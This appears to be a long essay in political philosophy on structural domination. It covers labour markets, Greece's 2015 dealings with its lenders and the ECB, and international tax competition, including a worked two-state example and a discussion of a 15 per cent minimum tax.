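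Structural domination in Gourevitch's sense does have dominators, though far more of them than Pettit would allow. A Roman slave had one owner, but slavery also depended on citizens who would catch runaways and oppose abolition. Gourevitch thinks the slave was subject to their wills as well, and that a worker is likewise subject to "many masters", who are all the owners of productive property. It is enough that these owners intend to defend the unequal ownership that leaves her without an alternative, even if they intend nothing towards her in particular or don't know that she exists.

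A conference paper called *Up Close and Personal* accepts nearly all of this argument except the claim that workers have many masters. If defending private ownership is enough to make someone a master, it is unclear why only owners should count. A think-tank employee who writes in praise of free markets also defends it, as does a worker who respects the property laws that force her to seek a wage. The paper treats all these people as causes of domination by employers. We can then object to the property system because it puts people under an employer's power, without adding a second kind of dominator. This is the facilitation view again, but used to support radical economic reform.

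The labour republicans' remedy supports this reply. In an economy made up entirely of cooperatives, most people would still have to join one to eat, but the Knights would have regarded that as freedom, so their complaint was mainly about having to work under a master. The reply works less well for someone who is out of work and spends every day trying to look employable. No boss has power over her yet, though she already behaves as if one did. On the facilitation view she is only at risk of domination, like the woman who arranges her life to avoid men, and that seems too weak a description of her position.

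### When the employer has no choice either

Another criticism is that employers are themselves constrained. A factory owner who wants to shorten the working day may lose her customers to rivals who don't. If competition determines how she treats her workers, it seems odd to call her their master. *Up Close and Personal* itself says that when kidnappers force a man at gunpoint to guard a prisoner, it is the kidnappers who dominate the prisoner, not the guard. But the pressure on the factory owner comes only from the market, so her case has no equivalent of the kidnappers.

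William Clare Roberts, a political theorist who reads Karl Marx as a kind of republican, concludes that the market itself dominates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his argument rests on two similarities between the market and slavery. First, a person's own judgement counts for little in both, since what a slave does depends on the owner's will, and producers who don't make what is most profitable go out of business. Second, neither allows contestation. A producer can fight her rivals with a better or cheaper product, but this is just more competition, which puts the same pressure on everyone else.

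This applies the boldest claim about structures to economics, and it explains why replacing cruel employers with decent ones may change so little. But on this account the market dominates the factory owner as well as her workers, even though she, unlike them, can sell the business and live on the proceeds. Describing both as dominated in the same way misses what is special about the workers' position. Employers also usually have more freedom than the argument allows, since competition may fix the wage but rarely determines the dress code or how a manager speaks to people.

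The encyclopedia also mentions warehouse and delivery workers to whom an algorithm assigns tasks and penalties, with no human manager to argue with. That seems a weaker case of domination without a dominator than Roberts's, because the workers' boss is still the company, which chose the software and can change it.

Nicholas Vrousalis, one of Roberts's critics, looks for a position between blaming individuals and blaming the market. *The Capitalist Cage*, his summary of his view on Justice Everywhere, begins with the film director Jean Renoir, who depicted war without blaming any person or class for it. Vrousalis argues that people can get caught up in a pattern of domination, and he applies the idea to capitalism, sexism and white supremacy. Agents and groups do wrong within such patterns, but a full list of what each of them did wrong, including in their relations with one another, would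 still leave out some of the wrong. It is difficult to say what this remaining wrong consists of, and whether "domination" is the right name for it.

Cicerchia (2022), in *Structural domination in the labor market*, agrees with the critics that Pettit's definition covers too little, because societies can produce domination unintentionally. But she thinks a theory that leaves out agency can't explain why the structure persists. In her account, the way work is organised gives people incentives to create arrangements on purpose, and those arrangements have dominating effects that nobody intended. For example, a manager might split a skilled job into simple tasks to save money. If managers throughout the industry do the same, workers everywhere become easy to replace and risk their jobs if they argue with a supervisor. The managers meant to cut costs, but together they have made every employer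 in the industry more powerful. This seems a better model than either the many masters or the market alone, since it shows what people do to maintain the structure and how they benefit from it.

### What counts as having no alternative

All these accounts of the labour market assume that workers have no reasonable alternative to finding an employer. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, asks what that means, since almost everyone has *some* alternative, if only begging. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed that an alternative is unacceptable if it is both worse than the option a person takes and particularly bad in itself. A surgeon whose only alternative is a well-paid job as a lecturer isn't forced to be a surgeon, because that alternative is worse but not particularly bad. Cohen compared options by their expected utility, roughly the value of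 their possible outcomes weighted by likelihood, but he didn't say how bad "particularly bad" is. Bryan considers Serena Olsaretti's suggestion that an option is unacceptable if taking it means sacrificing a basic need, but admits that borderline cases will remain.

Bryan then argues that having a reasonable alternative isn't enough. Suppose a programmer uses a capital grant to leave her job and start a small company. She no longer has an employer, but she can't make a living unless Apple and Google admit her app to their stores, on their terms. Bryan adds the independent production criterion, which concerns how far a person relies on the cooperation or permission of others to meet her basic needs through work, and how far she can force them to take account of her interests. Relying on others is harmless in itself, but it becomes dependence, and so structural domination in Bryan's sense,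 when a person lacks enough control over whether they cooperate and on what terms.

By this standard a basic income would have to be very generous. Some recent trials paid around $6,000 a year, which might cover an American household's groceries. A state that guaranteed everyone a job would do better, but private investors would still decide where most new businesses went. Whole communities can depend on such decisions. When Amazon sought a site for a second headquarters in 2017, 238 American cities bid for it, together offering billions of dollars in tax incentives, a private airport lounge and new street names. Bryan thinks regulation can stop companies from abusing their position but usually leaves them free to choose where to invest, so he concludes that the power to make that choice has to be transferred to others.

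Bryan's two cases don't show that domination can exist without a dominator, since Apple and Amazon are group agents. His criterion goes further, because he says dependence can hold between people who have never heard of each other. A village shopkeeper relies on her customers for her living and can't make them consider her interests when they decide where to shop. If that is dependence in his sense, her customers dominate her. He accepts that his account includes milder cases, but this one brings back the problem of cheap domination.

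It is still not obvious what calling Sandy or the worker dominated adds to saying that society has placed them unjustly. We can test this by removing the hardship and seeing whether any complaint remains. If a relative gave Sandy a flat, most of her complaint would disappear, though she would still have no say over where developers build or how the buses run. That lack of say matters where a council or zoning board decides such things without her. But where the outcome results from thousands of separate purchases, nobody has the control she lacks, and "unjustly placed" seems an adequate description.

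The worker's case is different. Even if her wages doubled and her employer were considerate, she would still spend her days under someone's orders, and she could only switch to another employer. "Dominated" describes this better than "unjustly placed", and it points to a different remedy, control over the workplace as well as better pay. But the word fits her so well because she ends up working for someone. The case for using it is much weaker when only prices constrain a person.

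### Garment workers and neighbouring peoples

Young extended her analysis to the world economy in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, which is about the people who sew clothes for export. Shops and brands in rich countries buy from contractors, who often pass the work on to smaller factories. Young blames managers who abuse their workers, but these managers also face rivals who will take the order for less. Governments in the producing countries say that they need the jobs and must compete with other poor states by keeping taxes low and regulation light. Sandy's city could at least change its housing policy, but no government has authority over the whole chain between a garment worker and a shopper on another continent.

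Young does speak of domination when she turns to relations between peoples. In *Self-determination as non-domination* (2005), she objects to the usual view that a people is self-determining if it controls its own territory and outsiders don't interfere. A powerful neighbour may not need to interfere, she argues, because it can "determine conditions under which the weaker party is forced to act". In her example, the United States government seldom tries to meddle in Mexico's internal affairs. But the two economies are so entwined and so unequal that it and private organisations based in the United States can narrow the options of Mexico's government and of many people who live under it. A rule of non-interference also leaves a majority free to dominate minorities inside its own borders.

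Young proposes non-domination as the standard instead. Outsiders should normally stay out of a people's affairs, but those harmed by its actions may claim a right to negotiate. Peoples who live close together need joint institutions where they can settle common problems as equals, and the weaker ones need material support to take part. Her model is indigenous peoples. Most of them want control over land and resources but not a separate state, and they often expect the surrounding state to help pay for their governments. For the same reasons she favoured a federation of many small Jewish and Palestinian units over two fully separate states, which would still have had to share scarce water and a very unequal economy. *Politics of Difference and Nationalism*, a critical reply, calls her opposition to nationalism untenable because she had earlier defended autonomy for oppressed groups, which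 seems to imply support for the nationalism of indigenous peoples.

Pettit could agree that the American government dominates Mexico, because that government is an agent with power over a weaker one. Young's claim also covers American firms and other private bodies, which have no common will and may never think about Mexico's government. She can call their combined effect domination only by relying on the words "structural consequences" in her older definition. Joint institutions would give Mexico a say in American trade or migration policy, but they would give it a say over the firms only if the two governments were willing and able to regulate them.

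## Greece and its lenders in 2015

American firms can narrow Mexico's options without acting together, but a government that needs a loan can usually name the people who decide whether it gets one. In *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, Ronzoni (2024) treats it as straightforward domination when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) imposes harsh reforms on a country in return for support. Greece in 2015 is a good test of that claim because there is a public record of who decided what.

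In 2010 private investors stopped lending to Greece at interest rates it could afford, and the IMF and the other euro-area states lent to it instead. Their conditions included deep cuts to wages, pensions and public services. By early 2015 the economy was about a quarter smaller than before the crisis, and one worker in four had no job. In January voters elected a government under Alexis Tsipras, who had promised to end the cuts.

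### From the June deadline to the August loan

The second loan programme was due to expire on 30 June 2015. The Eurogroup (2015), in which euro-area finance ministers meet, said Greece could receive the rest of the money only if it agreed a reform plan with the European Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the IMF. On 18 June the Eurogroup's president, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, still thought an extension was possible and said it was up to Greece to act next.

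On 26 June the Greek government rejected the institutions' plan and announced a referendum on it for 5 July, five days after the programme would end. It could have accepted the plan or called the vote earlier. The next day the finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis (2015), wrote to Dijsselbloem asking for an extension. The other eighteen ministers refused, and in a Eurogroup statement that Greece did not support, they blamed the Greek authorities for breaking off the talks "unilaterally". They could have granted a few more weeks, though some of them, including the German minister, would have needed their parliaments' approval. On 30 June the Eurogroup turned down another request, saying its reasons for refusing the first still held. The programme expired, and Greece missed a payment of about €1.5 billion to the IMF.

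Meanwhile Greeks were emptying their bank accounts. The banks could keep paying out only through emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), which is lending by a national central bank to banks that have run short of cash. The Bank of Greece made these loans, but the ECB's Governing Council could cap them by a two-thirds majority, and for months it had kept raising the cap. On 28 June, in the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015), the Council announced that it would hold the cap at its 26 June level, about €89 billion. The banks could no longer replace the cash that depositors took out, so the government closed them and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. The eighteen ministers had already written, in a statement published in Proto Thema's *Eurogroup conclusive statement on Greece shows support* (2015), that the end of the programme would require Greek measures to protect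 the financial system. The Governing Council could have raised the cap, and it said it was ready to reconsider.

In the referendum, 61.3 per cent voted No. The German broadcaster DW (2015) reported that Tsipras had said his government would carry out the result. But the plan's programme had already expired, and the vote couldn't oblige anyone outside Greece to offer better terms. The day after the vote, the ECB again left the cap unchanged. It also adjusted the "haircuts" on the banks' collateral, meaning the amounts by which a central bank marks down assets pledged for a loan.

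After a summit that lasted through the night of 12 July, Tsipras accepted terms at least as strict as those the voters had rejected. He could have refused, but Greece would probably have had to leave the euro, which most Greeks wanted to keep. On 16 July, hours after parliament passed the first measures, the ECB raised the cap on emergency lending by €900 million. The third programme, signed on 19 August, offered up to €86 billion over three years from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's permanent rescue fund. In return, Greece had to raise more from value-added tax, cut pension spending and put state assets into a fund intended to raise €50 billion. It also had to reach a budget surplus of 3.5 per cent of national income, before interest payments, by 2018. Other conditions covered Sunday trading and the ownership of pharmacies. The government had to agree relevant draft laws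 with the institutions before it put them to the public or to parliament.

### Money and rules

Blunt's distinction between personal and social sources of power builds on the political theorist Cécile Laborde's distinction between an agent's own attributes, such as strength or wealth, and institutional rules and customs. Laborde calls domination that rests on institutions "systemic". "Institution-based domination" is a less confusing name, because Gädeke uses "systemic" for disempowerment that needs no particular dominator, whereas Laborde always means that an agent has power over someone.

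The euro-area governments had power over Greece mainly because they had money, while the ECB's power came almost entirely from rules. Greece had given up its currency in 2001, so no Greek authority could independently create the cash that depositors wanted. That decision belonged to the ECB's Governing Council, whose twenty-five members included the governor of the Bank of Greece. The council could therefore force Greece's banks to close, which a rich foreign state can't normally do to a country, even though it can refuse to lend.

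The IMF's power has both sources, because its rules tie votes to financial contributions. According to the World Inequality Database (2026), the United States holds 16.6 per cent of the votes and the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, holds 41 per cent. A poor country would have to contribute 26 per cent of its national income to get the voting power that a rich country gets by contributing 1 per cent.

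Defenders of the facilitation view, such as Lovett, would say the rules only strengthened the power that the lenders already had over Greece. But the source of that power matters a good deal for the remedy. Forgiving Greece's debts would have weakened the finance ministers' power, but the Governing Council could still have capped emergency lending in the next crisis. A rule guaranteeing such lending to solvent banks might have kept the banks open, but the government would still have been short of money.

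Laborde (2013) also describes what she calls capability-denying domination, which depends on how badly off the weaker party is. In *Republicanism and Global Justice*, first published in 2010, she argues that republicans should want to curb the global inequalities behind it. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be, such as being well fed or taking part in politics. A party too poor to have basic capabilities can't refuse what a stronger party proposes. Lovett (2016), in *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, quotes her view that people in destitute states may be unable to set up republics. He adds that individuals will trade away some of their freedom to meet basic needs. For example, someone with no other income may reasonably take a job in a sweatshop, knowing that the boss will have unchecked power over them.

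A very poor government that needs a loan to import food or medicine fits Laborde's description well, but Greece fits it only loosely. Greece was fairly rich by world standards, with working courts and competitive elections. It couldn't refuse its lenders' terms because it had run out of cash in a currency it didn't control, which could happen to a much richer country. Lovett points out that what people regard as a basic need depends on what they have come to expect, so a Greek family could be in need without being destitute. But if every painful loss counts as denying a capability, the idea no longer has much to do with poverty. Enroth's *On the Uses of Republican Theory* quotes a passage in which Laborde separates the aim of ending absolute poverty from that of curbing dominant states. Greece's complaint is mainly about dominant states.

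### The state and its people

Tsipras and his ministers lost a negotiation, and it isn't obvious why a nurse in Thessaloniki who kept her job has grounds to complain. Gädeke agrees with Pettit that the domination of a state matters for its citizens' sake, but in *The Domination of States* she gives an unusual account of how it affects them.

She begins with a puzzle that Pettit and Christian List have studied, in which each member of a group has consistent views but the group does not. Suppose three ministers agree that the state must borrow if it spends more without raising taxes. The first expects more spending and no tax rise, the second expects more spending and a tax rise, and the third expects neither. Majorities then believe that spending will rise and that taxes won't, yet only one minister thinks the state must borrow. To act coherently, the ministers have to revise their judgements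 as a group, and they may adopt a view that most of them reject individually. The group's reasoning is therefore more than the sum of its members' opinions, even though only the members reason.

Gädeke concludes that whoever dominates a group dominates its members in their capacity to reason and choose together. For example, only a state can decide to run a free health service, and a dominated state may drop the plan and cut spending because it expects the powerful to object. The nurse then loses her part in a choice she could make only with other Greeks, even if her own plans are secure.

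Pettit would limit the claim against outside domination to states that represent their people, including some undemocratic states, provided they are effective and not oppressive. He thinks it would be "madness" to make an ideal of protecting oppressive or failed states, since that could license mass murder. Outside control might even reduce the domination people suffer at home. But he holds that every people has a claim of its own, however its state is organised, and in *A republican law of peoples* (2010) he argues for helping less fortunate peoples to acquire representative states.

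Gädeke replies that dominating an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, because even a people under a dictator keeps the collective power to take over the state and remake it. In her example, guerrillas overthrow the dictator of a small country that a much stronger neighbour dominates. They can build the republic they want only as long as the neighbour is pleased or indifferent. She applies the same reasoning to lenders such as the IMF. Citizens can protest against their lenders but can't take control of them as they might of their own state.

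A military dictatorship, led by colonels, ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974. If foreign lenders had held the same power then as in 2015, the democrats who replaced the colonels would have been subject to it too. The voters who elected Tsipras were in a similar but milder position, since earlier governments had signed the agreements he wanted to escape.

Gädeke also denies that good effects inside an oppressive state can justify dominating it. A powerful state that judges those effects alone already has the uncontrolled power that needs justifying. She adds that foreign pressure often strengthens local elites. She would allow outsiders to intervene only within shared institutions that control what they do.

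This is convincing about loans, since there is usually time to set up some control over lenders before the next crisis. It is less convincing when a government is killing its citizens and no shared institution will act. The only available rescue would then count as domination, and Gädeke would have to call it unjustified. It seems better to admit that the rescuers dominate the people and that this can be the lesser evil, which is close to Pettit's view. Pettit and Gädeke would agree about Greece in 2015, because its government plainly represented its people.

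### Were the lenders a dominator?

The lenders were easy to identify, but they were not a single body and did not always agree. In early July the IMF published an analysis showing that Greece needed debt relief, which several euro-area governments resisted, and the IMF lent no money under the third programme. This is not much of a problem for Pettit's theory, because the ECB, the IMF and each state were group agents, and the three institutions had put forward a joint proposal. On 27 June the eighteen ministers presented their measures as a complement to whatever the ECB might do, and the ECB welcomed their commitment the next day. The lenders were at least a latent team in Lovett's sense, since each could expect the others' support.

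Vrousalis (2016), in *Imperialism, Globalization and Resistance*, regards the IMF and similar bodies as largely tools that some states use to dominate others, which would make the governments the real dominators. This account doesn't fit the ECB very well, because the European Union's treaties forbid it to take instructions from governments.

The ECB had some discretion over emergency loans to Greek banks, though it could say that its rules left it no choice. It noted on 6 July that banks must provide sufficient collateral for these loans, and that Greek banks relied heavily on assets linked to the Greek state. But the Governing Council had to judge how much collateral was sufficient, and the state's finances depended on whether Greece would get another programme, which the other lenders were still deciding. Rules that limit what an official may do don't by themselves give the people affected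 any control, as with Blunt's admissions officer, who correctly turns away a dissenter.

The finance ministers also answered to their own voters. They could still have dominated Greece, just as an owner who must consult his business partners still dominates a slave who has no control over him. But the ministers' accountability raises the question of what the lenders owed to those voters. Taxpayers in other countries backed the loans, including Latvians, who were on average poorer than Greeks. If Greece could take the money and decide alone whether to repay it, Greek voters would have uncontrolled power over people who had no vote in Greece.

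That is a good reason to attach conditions to a loan. It supports budget targets far better than rules about pharmacies or a right for creditors to approve draft laws before parliament sees them. It also doesn't show that the lenders alone should choose the conditions. Gädeke suggests that peoples who receive aid should help make the policies attached to it and have ways to contest them, and that funding should not depend on the donors' goodwill. Lenders could accept much of this and still protect their taxpayers.

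They could also reply that Greece had consented. It had chosen to join the euro, its parliament approved the third programme by a large majority, and in September voters re-elected Tsipras. This matters more to whether Greece owes the money than to whether the lenders dominated it. The woman who gives a friend the key to her drinks cabinet can get it back at a day's notice, but Greece could reject the lenders' terms only by risking its place in the euro while its banks were shut. For that reason, the American labour republicans would have said that Greece assented to the terms without consenting to them.

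The objection that declining to lend isn't interference is harder to answer. The finance ministers had no general duty to fund Greece, and a person who withholds a favour doesn't usually dominate anyone. One could reply that the debts from earlier programmes left Greece unable to manage without new money, but most of its debt problem was older than those programmes.

The objection is much weaker as a defence of the ECB. Central banks normally lend to solvent banks during a panic, and Greece had given up the power to do this independently when it joined the euro. The Governing Council could withhold support that Greek depositors had reason to rely on, and those depositors could not make it consider their interests. The charge of agential domination is therefore stronger against the central bank than against the ministers, though the ministers had most of the money. If the ministers had refused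 to lend at all, Greece would have had to return to bond investors, who had no common representative Varoufakis could ask for an extension.

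## States that compete for mobile taxpayers

Even a government with no debt can lose control of its budget, because some taxpayers can move to a country with lower taxes or shift their profits there on paper. Every government therefore has to watch the others' tax rates. Economists call it tax competition when governments set their taxes strategically in response to one another, without cooperating. A government losing taxpayers to twenty other countries has no single party to negotiate with, whereas Greece could negotiate with its lenders.

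### A race between two states

In a hypothetical example, two states, Northland and Southland, each have taxable profits of 100 and a tax rate of 30 per cent, so each collects 30. Voters in both are happy with this. Then Northland cuts its rate to 20 per cent, and companies move 60 of Southland's taxable profits there. Northland now collects 20 per cent of 160, which is 32, while Southland collects 30 per cent of the remaining 40, which is 12. Southland matches the cut, the companies go back, and each state collects 20.

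| | Southland at 30% | Southland at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland at 30%** | 30 each | Northland 12, Southland 32 |
| **Northland at 20%** | Northland 32, Southland 12 | 20 each |

Northland collects more at the lower rate whatever Southland does: 32 instead of 30 if Southland stays at 30 per cent, and 20 instead of 12 if Southland cuts its rate too. The same holds for Southland, so both end up with 10 less than their voters wanted. Neither can return to 30 per cent alone without its revenue falling to 12. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

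The outcome depends on how easily the tax base moves. The first state to cut its rate gains revenue only if it attracts more than 50 of the other state's base, and the other state gains by matching the cut only if it has lost more than a third of its base. The outcome also depends on the states' sizes. If Northland had a base of only 10, it would collect 3 at the old rate, but 3.2 if it cut the rate to 20 per cent and attracted 6 from Southland. Southland would still collect 28.2, against 20 if it matched the cut, so it would accept the loss.

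Something like this happens in practice. *Profit shifting and tax competition policy* (Love, 2024) cites research by Philipp Genschel and Laura Seelkopf in which the winners include the governments and workers of small, well-governed democracies. Large countries lose, and the least developed countries are hit especially hard. The symmetrical example therefore makes tax competition look less harmful than it is, but it is useful because it shows that both states can lose control even when neither has an advantage over the other.

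Southland could say that it had no real choice but to cut its tax rate. Once it has done so, Northland can say the same about keeping its own rate low. Dietsch and Rixen (2014), in *Tax Competition and Global Background Justice*, observe that competitive pressure consists only of the competitors' own acts. They still call it a structural constraint on each competitor, because the competitors could remove it only by acting together.

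### What moves, and who pays

Dietsch and Rixen distinguish three kinds of mobile capital. The first is portfolio capital, such as shares and bank deposits, which rich people hide abroad to evade tax illegally. A review of Dietsch's later book *Catching Capital* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews repeats estimates that people hold about 10 per cent of Europe's liquid wealth offshore, 50 per cent of Latin America's and 70 per cent of the Middle East's. The second is paper profits. A company might make and sell shoes in one country but pay a subsidiary in another a large fee to use its own brand, so that the profit appears where tax is low. This is often legal. Love cites an estimate that multinationals shift 36 per cent of their profits to tax havens. The third is real investment, such as a new factory.

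Richer countries have not lost revenue in the way the example suggests. According to Dietsch and Rixen, the average corporate tax rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 50 per cent in 1975 to 25.7 per cent in 2010, but revenue from it stayed at about 2.5 per cent of national income. Governments lowered the rate but taxed a wider range of profits. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, puts the average rate at roughly 23 per cent in 2023. It notes that revenue has held up or grown, and concludes that the predicted race to the bottom did not happen.

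Dietsch and Rixen accept the revenue figures, but they think fiscal self-determination includes choosing how far to redistribute as well as how much to collect. Rich countries protected their revenue at the expense of redistribution. They moved part of the tax burden from capital to wages and consumption, and from multinationals to smaller domestic firms. They also flattened income tax, since a top personal rate far above the corporate rate would have encouraged rich individuals to take their income through companies.

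Poor countries did worse on both counts. Love cites United Nations figures showing that corporate taxes raise about 4 per cent of national income in developing countries, twice the share in developed ones, while personal income taxes raise only 2 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in developed countries. A state where many people work informally and the tax office is short of staff can't easily make up for lost corporate tax by collecting more from wages.

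Some scholars doubt that competition explains these changes. They argue that governments came to believe in low rates on capital and would have adopted them anyway. Dietsch and Rixen think competition explains much of the change, but agree that a country that flattened its taxes for its own reasons was exercising self-determination. Falling rates alone are therefore not enough to show domination, since a government may have chosen them freely.

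### An injustice that consists in a missing institution

*The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice* (Ronzoni 2009) briefly discusses tax competition as one of three examples, along with company relocations and tariffs that rise as a product becomes more processed. Ronzoni takes the idea of background justice from John Rawls. Rawls noticed that people can make a long series of fair deals and still leave the next generation so unequal that its members can't bargain on fair terms. He concluded that a society needs institutions, such as inheritance taxes, that keep restoring the conditions in which private deals are fair.

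Some philosophers deny that principles of distributive justice apply worldwide, because the world has no shared institutions like those of a state. Ronzoni instead asks whether states and individuals now deal with one another in conditions that only an institution could keep fair. If they do, the lack of such an institution does not excuse the unfairness. Northland and Southland have no unjust treaty to repeal or oppressive world tax office to reform. They can still legally set any tax rate they like, but they can no longer use that right to fund what their voters want, and neither can fix this alone. On Ronzoni's view, they therefore have reason to set up an institution that can.

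Internationalists believe that people have duties of justice across borders, but that these differ from the duties of fellow citizens. *Global Tax Governance* (2014) argues that internationalists must accept more supranational authority than they usually do, because states can't fulfil these cross-border duties without it. The argument is based on the harm that tax competition does to states, so it supports different regulation from the kind cosmopolitans want. Cosmopolitans apply the same principles of justice directly to all human beings.

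Ronzoni's background injustice resembles Young's structural injustice in that it can arise without anyone breaking a rule. Ronzoni's idea is narrower and easier to act on because it identifies something missing, and it doesn't depend on finding a dominator. States have no higher authority to complain to, so Ronzoni argues that they may have a duty to create one, at least for the matter in dispute.

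### Free states and their possible dominators

Cécile Laborde and Ronzoni went further in *What Is a Free State?* (2016) and treated such pressures as threats to freedom. They start from the old republican slogan that people can be free only in a free state. *Taking back control* (Jubb 2023), which is critical of their approach, says they want an international order that protects states from various sources of domination through means such as regulation and redistribution. Its purpose is to stop "the erosion of sovereign control of citizens over their domestic institutions". A country that holds regular elections but makes its most important decisions to reassure outsiders would not be a free state in this sense.

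Ronzoni's more recent restatement of the view keeps the idea of a dominator. She says that a people must not be dominated by other states, international organisations or "transnational actors" such as corporations. She adds that governments often adjust in advance to what such actors might do, and she thinks this can also happen in tax competition, which some countries use as a weapon against others.

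This argument is persuasive when a government keeps a tax low because it fears what one large company or one aggressive neighbour will do. Such a government behaves much like a slave who studies his owner's moods. The argument is less persuasive about Northland and Southland. Each can undercut the other, so if that ability is enough for domination, they dominate each other. Almost every one of the world's nearly two hundred states would then dominate dozens of others and be dominated by them. This again counts too many relationships as domination, and Laborde and Ronzoni would need a further condition, perhaps a lasting inequality of power, to avoid the problem.

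The philosopher Mark Rigstad would probably call the search for a dominator a mistake. He argues that Pettit's theory of relations between peoples, which Pettit calls a law of peoples, can't deal with structural sources of global domination. In his view, Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are, overrates the self-sufficiency of states as a way to prevent domination inside them, and conceives of domination too narrowly, as an evil that identifiable agents must impose intentionally or negligently. As a result, Rigstad argues, Pettit's republicanism is less egalitarian than it promises to be, in much the same way as Rawls's law of peoples.

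The first criticism fits tax competition well, since it is hard to say how much tax base belongs to one people when 60 per cent of it can leave. But Pettit has a partial reply to the third. The sovereign liberties he grants to peoples don't include emptying a shared fishery, and undercutting other countries' tax rates is like overfishing, because it raises extra revenue only while those countries hold back. Pettit could therefore support limits on undercutting without deciding whether it is domination. This answers Rigstad on policy, but it leaves open whether Northland's ability to cut its rate made Southland unfree even before Northland did so.

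openDemocracy's *Republicanism and tax justice* takes a position between the two. It argues that a state can undermine other states' ability to govern themselves, and even their inclination to do so, without dominating them politically or economically, and uses tax as the example. This seems the best description of Northland and Southland. Republicans have good reason to object to what happens to both states, because their citizens lose control over something they should control together. It doesn't follow that anyone else has gained control over them. A large company that can bargain over its own rate is a different matter, because it can say what it wants in return for staying.

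### Membership and intention

Ronzoni called for more research on tax competition, and Dietsch and Rixen took up the question of which kinds are unjust. Their first principle, membership, is that people and companies should pay tax where they are members, meaning where they benefit from public services and infrastructure. They compare a profit-shifting company to a man who belongs to a cheap gym but uses his card to get into an expensive one. The expensive gym's members, who pay for its better machines, have a fair complaint against him.

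This would rule out competition for hidden wealth and for paper profits. Governments would have to give up strict bank secrecy and exchange tax information automatically. Dietsch and Rixen also favour treating each multinational as a single company and dividing its worldwide profit among countries by a formula based on property, sales and payroll. If the 60 that left Southland moved only on paper, Southland would get it all back under the membership principle. If companies moved real factories, they became members in Northland, which the principle allows. Dietsch and Rixen admit that competition for factories might get fiercer once companies could no longer shift profits on paper.

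Their second principle, the fiscal policy constraint, is meant for those cases. It was originally a test of intention alone, under which a government should cut a tax only if it would still do so if the cut attracted no foreign capital. In the published version, a cut is illegitimate only if it fails this test and also reduces states' overall ability to make their own fiscal choices.

Dietsch and Rixen use two invented cases to explain why both parts are necessary. In the first, the English want a smaller state than the Swedes do and lower their corporate tax for that reason. Swedish capital moves to England, but a ban on all harmful outcomes would unfairly make the English keep, for Sweden's sake, a tax they don't want. In the second, Belgium builds excellent infrastructure to attract foreign firms, and its neighbours respond by improving their own. A ban on all strategic intentions would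 rule this out, even though everyone may gain. In Dietsch and Rixen's view, Ireland fails on both counts. Its corporate rate stayed between 10 and 12.5 per cent for decades, and it attracted up to a quarter of American companies' investment in Europe.

Now suppose that the 60 consisted of real factories. Without them, Northland would have collected only 20 from its lower rate, and its voters wanted 30. Northland would not have cut its rate without the factories, so the cut was strategic. It also left neither state able to fund what its voters wanted. Dietsch and Rixen would therefore prohibit it.

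Southland responded by cutting its own rate, also only to attract capital, and this reduced the two states' combined revenue from 44 to 40. Under a literal reading of the principle, this cut seems to be a second offence, although Southland was only defending itself. Dietsch and Rixen could reply that they want an International Tax Organization, modelled on the World Trade Organization, to settle such disputes. If it had made Northland reverse its cut, Southland would have had nothing to match.

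A more basic limit of the principle is that it requires governments to behave fairly but doesn't guarantee that each state controls its own budget. Suppose Northland's voters really do want a smaller state and are content with 20, so Northland cuts its rate and the same factories arrive. The cut is now legitimate, like England's, but Southland is still left with 12. Dietsch and Rixen accept this, because countries with different preferences will always constrain one another to some extent. Southland could therefore suffer much of what Laborde and Ronzoni complain about even if every government obeyed the principle.

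The test of intention would also be difficult to apply, because a government can always claim that its voters wanted lower taxes. Dietsch and Rixen would have the tribunal rely on observable evidence, such as data on capital flows. They would ban special tax regimes for foreigners outright, since they see no plausible purpose for these except to attract foreign capital. A poor country that cuts taxes to attract money for hospitals would also fail the test. Dietsch and Rixen reply that richer countries may owe it direct help. That is a fair answer if the help arrives, but they don't say what the country may do if it doesn't.

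### Is it only competition?

When a baker lowers her prices and takes customers from the baker across the street, nobody thinks she dominates him. On Lovett and Pettit's view, the customers who leave him don't dominate him either. Why should it be different when states compete for taxpayers?

Unlike states, bakers compete under laws that their fellow citizens made and can change. If price wars led bakers to put sawdust in the bread, parliament could forbid it. Northland and Southland, as Ronzoni points out, have no parliament above them. A baker who fails can also take up a different trade, perhaps with help from the state, but a people can't stop being a people. These differences support regulating tax competition, but they don't mean that Northland dominates Southland.

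Supporters of tax competition also argue that it has benefits. The economist Charles Tiebout described an ideal world in which people move to whichever place offers the mix of taxes and services they like best. Others say competition restrains politicians who would otherwise spend too much. A republican could restate this second argument in terms of domination, since governments are among the most dangerous dominators and a government has less power over people who can leave.

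Dietsch and Rixen assume, for simplicity, that governments perfectly follow their citizens' preferences, which they admit is unrealistic. If Southland's ministers had been spending 10 of its 30 on palaces, a fall to 20 might be an improvement, but tax competition doesn't ensure that ministers will give up the palaces before they close schools. The threat to leave also mainly protects people who own mobile capital. A nurse in Southland can't move her salary to Northland on paper, and she may pay more tax because others can. Pettit wants citizens to share control of their state equally, but the threat to leave gives owners of mobile capital much more influence than other citizens.

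The argument that tax competition disciplines governments is still a reasonable one for letting people and factories move, especially out of countries where citizens have no other hold over the government. Dietsch and Rixen's principles would preserve some of this discipline, because governments with high taxes would still lose some of their tax base. The argument is a poor defence of secret bank accounts and profits shifted on paper, because those taxpayers haven't left and still use the roads and courts. ICLE also makes an economic case that corporate taxes discourage investment and depress wages. Voters might choose lower corporate taxes for that reason, but it doesn't justify taking the choice away from them.

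### A floor of 15 per cent

In 2021, as Love recounts, 136 countries agreed on a major reform of corporate taxation, the "two-pillar solution". One pillar would let countries tax more of the profits of large multinationals that have customers there. The other is a minimum tax of 15 per cent. AIER's *When the President Does It, It's Not Illegal*, an attack on the minimum tax by an American free-market institute, quotes leaders' aim to "halt the race to the bottom". The tax is therefore a useful test of whether states can agree to change a structure that none of them controls alone.

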